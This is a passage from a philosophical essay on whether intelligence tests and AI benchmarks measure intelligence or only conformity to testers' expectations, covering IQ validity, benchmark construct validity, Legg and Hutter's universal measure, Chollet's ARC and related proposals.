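The next problem was which fluid to use. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers that agree at freezing and boiling disagree in between, and nobody could say which fluid expanded evenly without already knowing the temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This test could rule out a type of thermometer, since two different readings of the same temperature can't both be right, but it couldn't prove that a type was accurate. Soon afterwards William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used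 the theory of heat engines to define temperature independently of any particular fluid, and physicists could then work out small corrections even to the air thermometer.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People begin with a standard they have some reason to trust, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. This is a good answer to the premise that testers can draw only on what they already know, expect or value. The makers of thermometers expected at first that water always boils at the same temperature, and they learned from their own instruments that it doesn't.

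### Whether intelligence tests have taken the same steps

Intelligence tests began by matching ordinary judgement, but are now sometimes used to overrule it. In 2015 the economists David Card and Laura Giuliano reported on a large Florida school district that used to consider children for its gifted programme mainly when a parent or teacher nominated them. In 2005 the district began giving every second-grade child a short nonverbal test, followed by a full IQ test for high scorers. The placement rate rose by 80 percent among Black pupils and 130 percent among Hispanic pupils, which suggests that many able children had gone unnoticed.

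But the district defined a gifted child largely by an IQ score, so the new procedure was bound to look like a correction by that standard. To say that the teachers were wrong, we need some reason to trust the test over them. Consistency, which was Regnault's kind of reason, favors the test up to a point, since a child usually gets similar scores from two examiners, while two teachers may have quite different opinions of her.

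Tests do much worse at comparing generations. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), the political scientist James Flynn reported that young Dutch men called up for military service in 1982 had scored about 20 IQ points higher on items from Raven's Matrices than those called up in 1952. By the standards of 1982, the average man of 1952 had an IQ of about 80. Anyone who took the scores at face value would have had to conclude that the typical young Dutch man of 1952 was slow-witted. Flynn used ordinary judgement to reject that conclusion as absurd, and decided that the tests measured something only weakly related to intelligence.

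The tests also disagreed with one another, as Regnault's mercury thermometers did, because people's scores had risen much more on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic. Scores can still be useful for comparing people of the same age in the same country, just as a thermometer whose zero has drifted can still show which of several cups of tea is hottest. But scores from different decades aren't comparable readings of one fixed quantity.

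Psychologists also have no accepted theory, like Kelvin's for temperature, of what intelligence is an amount of. A modern IQ is a position within an age group, so a gap of ten points has no known meaning as an amount of ability. Intelligence testing seems to have got about as far as the thermoscope. That is enough to answer the charge that a test made from people's expectations can never correct them, but it doesn't justify the confidence some testers have placed in a number.

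### Why people who do well on one test do well on others

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and even in tasks such as telling musical notes apart. He explained this with a general factor, called *g*, plus abilities specific to each test. Later psychologists found the same pattern in almost every mental ability they tested. People who know more words also tend to be better at rotating shapes in their heads and at repeating lists of digits backwards. In a broad set of tests, a single factor usually accounts for somewhat under half of the differences in people's scores.

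Testers could have produced this pattern by throwing out items that didn't fit, as Terman did. Wendy Johnson and colleagues reported a better check in *Just One g* (2004). They gave 436 adults three large sets of tests, designed by different psychologists with different ideas about what to include. They estimated a general factor from each set separately, and the correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. If each set mainly measured how well people guessed its designer's expectations, it would be odd for all three to rank people in almost the same way. Richardson could still answer that the designers shared a culture.

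Test scores can have a common factor without having a common cause in the brain. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if the mind had a very large number of small independent processes and each test used a random selection of them. If each test uses half of the processes, two tests will share a quarter of all the processes, which is half of what either test uses, so their scores will correlate at 0.5 without any general ability. In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, that abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from books, which helps her solve problems and learn more words.

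The choice between these explanations matters a good deal on the causal account of validity. If Spearman was right, a total score can measure general intelligence, because one thing causes people to do well across different tests. If Thomson or van der Maas was right, no such thing exists, and an IQ summarizes many real abilities, much as physical fitness sums up the condition of a person's heart, lungs and muscles. The correlations alone aren't enough to show which explanation is right. But on all three, people score well because of something they can do, which contradicts the definitional reading of the conformity objection.

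### How well scores predict performance at work

Lippmann had also asked whether people with high scores do well outside the test. School results are the easiest evidence to collect. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children for *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007) and found a correlation of 0.81 between general ability at age eleven and a general factor in their examination results at sixteen. But school examinations are fixed tests too, and a critic can say that children who give expected answers at eleven go on giving them at sixteen. Performance at work is a better check, because results such as whether a repaired pump leaks don't depend on anyone's expectations.

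For about two decades, the standard figure for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The observed correlations are much lower. Schmidt and Hunter adjusted them upward for errors in supervisors' ratings of the workers and for restriction of range. If a firm hires only people with high scores, the job performance of low scorers is never measured, and the correlation among the people hired is smaller than it would be among all applicants.

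Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined the second adjustment in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). Many of the original studies had tested current employees who were hired without using the test. The test hadn't removed the low scorers from these groups, so there was little to correct, but researchers had applied a large correction anyway. Without it, the estimate fell to 0.31, below the 0.42 for interviews that ask every applicant the same questions. In 2024, Sackett and another group of colleagues looked only at studies from this century and got an estimate of 0.22.

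A correlation is easier to judge as a probability. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants has a ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π chance of also being the better worker, where *r* is the correlation.

| Estimate | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 60% |
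| Sackett and colleagues, 2024 | 0.22 | 57% |

In *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (2015), Richardson and Sarah Norgate had already disputed the older figure. They distrusted the corrections, and Sackett's work supports their doubts about at least one of them. They also pointed out that "job performance" in these studies nearly always means a supervisor's opinion, which can depend on whether the supervisor likes the worker. Even a real link between test scores and job performance might come from confidence or low anxiety, which help people both in a test and at work.

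Some evidence doesn't rely on supervisors. In the 1980s the United States armed forces had service members perform tasks from their own jobs while observers scored each step. Entrance-test scores predicted these results too, although only moderately. Favouritism therefore can't easily explain the whole link, but the results don't rule out confidence as an explanation.

A correlation of 0.22 doesn't necessarily mean that the tests measure intelligence badly, because job performance also depends on effort, health, experience and colleagues. But if even a good measure of intelligence would predict job performance only weakly, then a weak prediction is also weak evidence that the test is a good measure. The job studies make it unlikely that scores reflect nothing beyond the test itself, though for a particular applicant, 57 percent isn't much better than a coin toss.

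### Giving a machine the human tests

The most direct way to apply this work to AI is to test machines for each ability that psychologists have found in people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Definition of AGI*, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of correlations among tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises one version of the theory, which has over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as visual processing above them, and a general factor at the top.

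Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven out of ten for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

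GPT-5's zero for memory storage shows a serious gap that a benchmark of exam questions would have missed. Its total of 57 out of 100 is harder to interpret because it depends on how the abilities are weighted. *A Definition of AGI* weights all ten equally to reward breadth, which is reasonable but doesn't come from the theory. Without memory storage and speed, GPT-5 would get 54 of the remaining 80 marks, or about 68 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also separates the human theory, which originated independently, from the later choices about how to adapt and weight the tests. It adds that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it.

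A deeper problem with borrowing the theory is that psychologists identified the human abilities by studying how people differ, so it covers little of what nearly all people can do, such as remembering some of the previous day. An average of ten scores is a fair summary of a person because someone who is good at one thing is usually at least passable at the rest, but GPT-5's full marks in mathematics did not indicate how good its memory was. Cronbach and Meehl would presumably have asked for fresh validation before anyone used the scale on a new kind of test-taker. Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer their score as a direct predictor of what work AI will automate.

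### Predicting success on tasks a model hasn't seen

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts with the tasks instead. It defines 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or modelling other people's minds, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was out. It may rate level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. One scale rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common question during training.

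Writing the scales took human judgement, but a language model, GPT-4o, applied them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels that five people had agreed on. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 on the natural science scale.

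This measure improves on an ordinary benchmark score because it doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test includes. Llama-3.1-405B got 62 percent of the natural-science questions right. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its score would fall below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would be the same. Unlike an IQ, the figure also doesn't depend on who else took the test.

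But people wrote the scales, so a critic could say that an ability of 4.3 only shows how well a model meets Zhou's expectations. Zhou and colleagues accept that there is no ground truth for the levels. They respond by using the levels to make predictions that could prove wrong. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from a question's demands whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared this program with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a cruder method that used averaged word meanings. The results below give the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

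| What the predictor had not seen | Demand scales | Trained language model | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The scales gave no advantage over the two rival predictors on familiar questions, but a growing one as the questions became less familiar. We would hope to see this if the scales describe something real about the questions, because a predictor that had only learned the quirks of its training set should do worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, as both rivals did. A predictor scoring 0.75 still makes many mistakes, and the score was only 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model and the strongest of the fifteen. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions.

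The work appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by the company's researchers, claims about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The 2025 version reports 0.88 for predictions about GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks, but this is a ranking score like those in the table, not a percentage of correct predictions. On whole new benchmarks, the score was 0.83.

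### Whether benchmarks agree when they should

Construct validation also gives two simpler checks that anyone with enough scores can run. Scores on tests of the same attribute should correlate (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different attributes should correlate less (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, for which AI researchers have several benchmarks. If these all measure the same ability, their scores should correlate to some extent.

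In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on a large scale, giving 56 benchmarks to 53 language models. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on answer format. They then sorted the other 48 by what each claimed to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge passed the first check and mostly failed the second. Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated with each other, but they often correlated just as well with scores on knowledge benchmarks. This resembles Spearman's discovery and has the same range of explanations, but it may also reflect the range of model sizes. The openly available models in the sample had between half a billion and 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).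 Testing them together is a bit like testing three-year-olds and eighteen-year-olds together, when even shoe size would correlate with reading. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate out a general dimension of ability.

Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. For instance, model rankings on two benchmarks that were both presented as measures of bias might have little to do with each other. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks were badly made, since bias may be several different things. Their finding about scoring is harder to excuse, because sharing a format, such as multiple choice or marking by another language model, was about twice as strong a predictor of agreement between two benchmarks as measuring the same concept. Much of what these benchmarks measure is apparently how a model copes with a particular kind of test.

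The clearest case is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy rankings of models matched the rankings from reasoning benchmarks more closely than those from other bias benchmarks. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, said in an interview reported by TecnoAndroid that a prejudiced system will also pass if it is clever enough to spot the trick. On the causal account, BBQ's accuracy score isn't a valid measure of bias if scores differ mainly because models differ in reasoning.

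This strongly supports the evidential reading of the conformity objection, at least for some benchmarks. But Desai and colleagues could find the fault in BBQ only because scores reflect something besides the answer key. If a score measured only agreement with the test's writer, we would not expect BBQ's rankings to match those of reasoning tests written by other people. Some benchmarks also passed. Tests of over-refusal, designed to catch models that turn down harmless requests, clearly measured something different from tests of whether models refuse harmful ones.

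Most benchmark makers don't look for faults like this. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 35.2 percent of the articles compared the new benchmark with others on similar subjects, and only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. These shares are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete tasks from the real world.

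The last figure is perhaps the most worrying, because benchmarks can give similar results and still be wrong. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that uses easy numbers because contestants can't use calculators. Language models have had trouble with larger numbers, so a model could do well on the AIME and then fail at similar problems with the awkward numbers that turn up in practice. A second benchmark made from another calculator-free competition would probably rank the models in much the same way and miss the same weakness.

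## The case that intelligence is relative to a chosen standard

Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, ends with a short section on intelligence as "an emotional concept". Turing thought that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. People who can explain and predict its behaviour feel little temptation to call it intelligent, so two people may disagree about the same machine because one of them has worked out its rules. In his example, a weak chess player exchanges moves with someone in another room, who is either another weak player or a person following written rules. Turing had tried a version of this and thought the first player might find it hard to tell which opponent he had. The person following the rules would presumably see no intelligence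 in the moves.

Turing was describing how an observer's knowledge affects the verdict. Some philosophers and AI researchers go further and hold that the observer must also decide what counts as success. Every ranking of minds then depends on which tasks are chosen and how much each one matters, and a test is legitimate once the tester states those choices. For example, a model that reasons well but slips on awkward numbers is good at mathematics by the standard of the AIME and bad by an accountant's, and on this view there is no further question of how good at mathematics it really is.

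### A word that describes and praises

When we call someone courageous, we describe how they act in danger and also approve of it. Philosophers use the term "thick" for concepts that both describe and evaluate. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a thick concept, like health or well-being, so anyone who defines or measures it has to decide which behaviour is desirable.

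On this view, definitions of AGI reflect a choice of standard. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee. A trading program might pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test but fail Wozniak's.

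Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hold that the disagreement between Pinker and Deutsch about goals also involves a choice of values. If intelligence is only skill at reaching given goals, developers can make a machine more intelligent without giving it any ability to question its orders. But if intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing, a machine that objects to an assignment may be showing intelligence.

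Choosing a standard involves a value judgement, but the results measured against it can still be matters of fact. Doctors have to decide whether health includes being able to climb stairs, but whether a patient can climb them is a fact. People also reject some standards as having nothing to do with intelligence, such as any that would rank a brick highest.

### A formula that includes every task

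If the problem is that testers choose the tasks, they could try including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed a measure that does this. After surveying many definitions, they described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern. An agent's score is

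Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ.

Here π is the agent, defined by the rule it uses to choose its next action from everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts for 1/1,024 as much. The sum covers every environment that a program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.

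There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones because of Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count for more in its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

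The measure ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that only records which actions have brought rewards scores higher, since doing so is useful in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how people would do. They thought humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the senses.

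Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no method can find the shortest program for everything. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the measure into a practical test and found this was not straightforward.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

Legg and Hutter discuss the objection that the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, makes their measure impossible. According to the theorem, all methods of searching for good solutions perform equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem has equal weight.

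Suppose a forecaster sees three days of weather, each either sunny or rainy, and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day records. Any three days can be followed by either sun or rain, so every forecasting rule predicts the fourth day correctly in exactly 8 of the 16. Across all 16 records, a forecaster who always expects the weather to stay the same does no better than one who always expects it to change.

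This result depends on counting all 16 records equally. If the two records with no change (four sunny days or four rainy ones) count three times as much as the others, the total weight is 20. The forecaster who expects no change now scores 12 out of 20, or 60 percent, and the one who expects change scores 8, or 40 percent. Legg and Hutter make essentially this reply. They don't weight environments equally, so the theorem doesn't apply to their measure.

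The theorem therefore shows that a ranking needs unequal weights, which someone has to choose or find, not that all minds are equally intelligent. One way to find them is to look at the world people live in, where weather tends to persist and unsupported objects fall. But these weights may favour a different agent from Legg and Hutter's. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by their ideal agent, which starts with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving system would do much better on Earth and worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

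### How a change of machine can reverse a ranking

K, the length of the shortest program for an environment, depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program for chess can be a single word. Legg and Hutter therefore have to measure K on a particular computer, which they call the reference machine.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market, with K values of 2 and 5. Their weights are 2^(−2), or 1/4, and 2^(−5), or 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the market, and agent B expects the reverse. A's score is 0.8/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.206, and B's is 0.2/4 + 0.8/32, or 0.075. On another reference machine the K values could be swapped, which would also swap the agents' scores.

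| K of the maze | K of the market | Score of agent A | Score of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.206 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.075 | 0.206 |

The two agents haven't changed at all, but the ranking has reversed. With equal weights they would have tied.

A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator comes with it, so changing the machine can raise K by no more than the length of the translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this limit is enough for predicting a sequence, because a change of machine adds only a fixed number of errors. But it doesn't protect a ranking, since a change of three bits reversed the one above and translators between real programming languages are far longer. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, though a few lines later they called the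 measure objective.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They used AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all environments with the weights 2^(−K). If AIXI and the scorer use the same reference machine, no agent can score higher than AIXI.

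Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which an agent that starts with AIXI's first action never receives any reward, while an agent that starts with any other action receives the maximum reward forever. They then give this environment, say, 99.9 percent of the total weight and leave 0.1 percent for all the others. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that happens to start differently scores at least 0.999. These weights still satisfy the formal requirements for a universal measure, because every environment has a positive weight.

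The weights given to environments can also make almost any agent look highly intelligent. For example, an environment could behave normally as long as the agent does nothing, and cut off all reward forever once the agent acts. If this environment has enough weight, an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as we like. The scoring rule then rewards agents for following a policy that somebody wrote down beforehand, which is what the conformity objection accuses testers of doing.

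Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence by this measure is "entirely subjective". They think we should regard their rigged machines as unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. A tester could require that the reference machine be easy to translate to and from some trusted machine, but would then have to say which machine to trust. The requirement also might not exclude much, because ordinary programs may need only about ten extra bits to run on one of the rigged machines.

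Some comparisons of minds are not arbitrary, even though the measure taken over all environments is "entirely subjective". If a third agent expected a reward of 0.9 in both the maze and the market, it would beat A and B whatever the K values. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can have such an advantage over another in every computable environment, because someone can always construct an environment that favours the other. But people rarely care about all computable environments. On a limited set of tasks, one system may well be better than another at every task, and it then ranks higher under every choice of weights.

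### Chollet's standard: learning from little

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, accepted in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test needs a standard, and he tried to state his in full. He was dissatisfied with benchmarks that reward skill, because developers can give a system skill at almost any game by supplying enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

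If two people become equally good at a card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 2,000, the first seems to have the quicker mind, unless she already knew a similar game. Similarly, for each task, Chollet's formula divides how far the learner had to go beyond what it already knew by the sum of its prior knowledge and its experience. It then averages the results over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much we value skill at each.

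Chollet's definition can produce a very different ranking from Legg and Hutter's. They write that they don't care whether a high-scoring agent uses a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of stored answers. By his definition, such a table would have almost no intelligence, because somebody had to put all the knowledge into it beforehand.

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to fit his definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks are meant to be new to everyone and to require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist, that some things act with a purpose, and that things can be counted.

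Chollet took human prior knowledge as his standard partly because learning efficiency means little unless the tester knows what the learner already knew. A puzzle that depends on English spelling, for example, partly measures how much English someone has seen. Every test must assume some prior knowledge, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner with no assumptions has no reason to prefer one rule to another. Relying on the assumptions people are born with lets people and machines take the same test on roughly equal terms. Chollet also thought researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence.

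Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that he assumes a range of tasks that "fit within the human experience", although people's experience varies a great deal. He could reply that he has stated his assumptions, so a critic can propose others. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) makes a more modest criticism, accepting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubting that it is all people mean by the word. For example, a young child may learn a new language faster than her grandfather, but most people would trust his judgment over hers in a legal dispute.

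*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the separate problem that ARC might measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. This is a criticism of the test rather than the definition. Even if everyone accepted efficient learning as the standard, someone would still have to show that efficiency at learning grid puzzles correlates with efficiency at learning other things.

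The definition is also hard to apply to language models. A tester can ask a child which card games she knows, but hardly anyone can say how much a model learned about puzzles like these from its training data. The cost of running a system is much easier to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, reports that systems of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and treats this as support for Chollet's idea. But that comparison measures running costs, not how much experience a system needed to learn. Legg and Hutter had already argued that the resources a system needs to run are irrelevant to its intelligence. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

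### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think no single scale of intelligence will work. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do this across a wide range of goals and environments. To get one number, a tester would have to divide everything a mind might do into types of task, decide how much each type matters, and combine the scores. A system might score 3.56 on Model X, but there would always be an about equally plausible Model Y that gave a very different score.

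They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman ability at some tasks and mistakes at others that few people would make. Human abilities are also an odd selection from everything a mind could do. People learn to speak easily, but they are bad at abstract logic, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

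Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly can get it wrong after researchers alter it too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics who take such errors as proof that the classifier never understood anything. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this shows they lack general intelligence.

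They also conclude, with good evidence, that success on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad ability in a machine. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a small program from 2003 that scored fairly well on many IQ tests, though it plainly could do nothing else.

The point about bizarre mistakes is easier to abuse, because a company could call every failure of its product "strange intelligence". A self-driving car that mistakes a white lorry for the sky is unsafe, even if the mistake is reasonable for a mind of that kind. Calling the mistake strange only means that we can't use it to judge the system's other abilities.

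How much the rankings from Model X and Model Y differ also depends on the systems being ranked. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on reasoning benchmarks usually did well on knowledge benchmarks too, so two plausible ways of weighting reasoning and knowledge would put most of those models in much the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single scale loses information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Their argument is strongest for comparing a language model with a person or an octopus, and much weaker for comparing two versions of the same model.

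Some versions of the view even deny that we can compare different kinds of mind. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, discuss the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. The same method would fail badly in a forest, where remembering landmarks works better. If we judge each creature only by how well it copes with its own surroundings, every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes among them. The relative view still allows comparison, because someone can choose a standard, such as finding the way home in unfamiliar country, and judge an ant, a pigeon and a robot by it.

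### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) suggest in *On the Measure of a Model* that AI researchers measure generality instead of trying to measure intelligence. They think people who test for intelligence usually assume that a system should do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent them all, and that a real property called intelligence explains the results, but they keep only the first of these assumptions.

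Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three games, and it learns to play them. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to give the robot "athletic intelligence", a single quantity from which skill at every game would follow, and finds that no such quantity suits all three. The example is hypothetical, so it shows only that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a general ability. Determining whether a general ability exists requires the kind of evidence that Spearman and Thomson argued about.

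Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from some distribution of tasks, which they call Q. Q determines how much each task counts, as the weights do in Legg and Hutter's formula. If most of the tasks in Q are mazes, agent A from the earlier example is more general than agent B, and if most are markets, B is more general than A. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample, but someone still has to decide what it should represent. Their proposal does make that choice harder to overlook. A reader told that a model succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks a company's clerks do is more likely to ask which tasks were chosen than a reader told that the model has an IQ of 120.

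They also recognise that an average can hide whether a model fails only at the hardest tasks or only at trivial ones. They therefore plot a model's success against the difficulty of the tasks, and define generality a second way, as 1 divided by the spread of this curve. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 4 has a generality of about 0.4. The second model is rated less general even though it can do everything the first can and more. The figure may be useful alongside a measure of how much a model can do, but not as a replacement for it.

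### Whether a declared standard is still the tester's expectation

A critic could say that this concedes the conformity objection, because the tester still chooses the standard, even when they announce it. Defenders of the relative view can agree but reply, as defenders of intelligence tests do, that choosing a standard doesn't determine how well people meet it, just as choosing the length of a marathon doesn't determine who wins.

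They can also question the contrast in the objection's conclusion that a score shows conformity "and not intelligence", which assumes that intelligence exists apart from any standard. When Deutsch says that creating an explanation shows more intelligence than winning at chess, he is also applying a standard, though not the chess tester's. This is a good answer to the definitional reading of the objection, because a test isn't flawed for failing to measure something that doesn't exist.

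But someone who holds the relative view can say only that Deutsch's chemist failed by the standard of dyes and succeeded by the standard of useful discoveries, even if looking beyond the dye seems the more intelligent thing to do. A tester could declare in advance that looking beyond the goal will count, but couldn't say in advance which new goals would be improvements. A judge would have to decide that afterwards, as Deutsch wanted.

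Declaring a standard also isn't enough to make something an intelligence test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe an early attempt at a universal test, in which people and some simple learning programs did the same exercises through different interfaces. The test had an explicit standard, drawn from the mathematics of complexity. People did not clearly outperform the programs, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". They may well have been right, but they could not have reached that conclusion if declaring a standard were enough. They relied on the ordinary judgement that people are more intelligent than those programs, much as Flynn had relied on ordinary judgement about the Dutch conscripts.

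People can weight tasks in many ways, but they will stop calling the result intelligence if it gets too many clear cases wrong, so the standard is less of a free choice than the relative view suggests. But nearly all the clear cases are humans or animals, so they give little guidance about a machine that writes good proofs and can't remember what happened yesterday.

Declaring the standard limits the claims that anyone can base on a score. If Terman had presented his scale as a measure of how well Californian children did the kind of thing that schools reward, Stoddard could hardly have used the army's results to judge the intelligence of a whole nation. A declared standard also gives test-takers something specific to dispute, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people affected by AI to have a say in what developers count as intelligent. Terman had a good reason to keep his answer key secret,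 but he could still have told parents which abilities he had chosen to count and why.

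## Whether a right answer is more than an expected answer

The conformity objection assumes that a successful response is one the tester expected. This is nearly true of some tests. A child passes a vocabulary item only by giving a definition that the answer key allows. But the rules of chess define a win without prescribing the moves, so a player can win with a move nobody had thought of. The objection is strongest when the key lists the accepted responses, and it applies even to number series, which seem to be among the most objective test questions.

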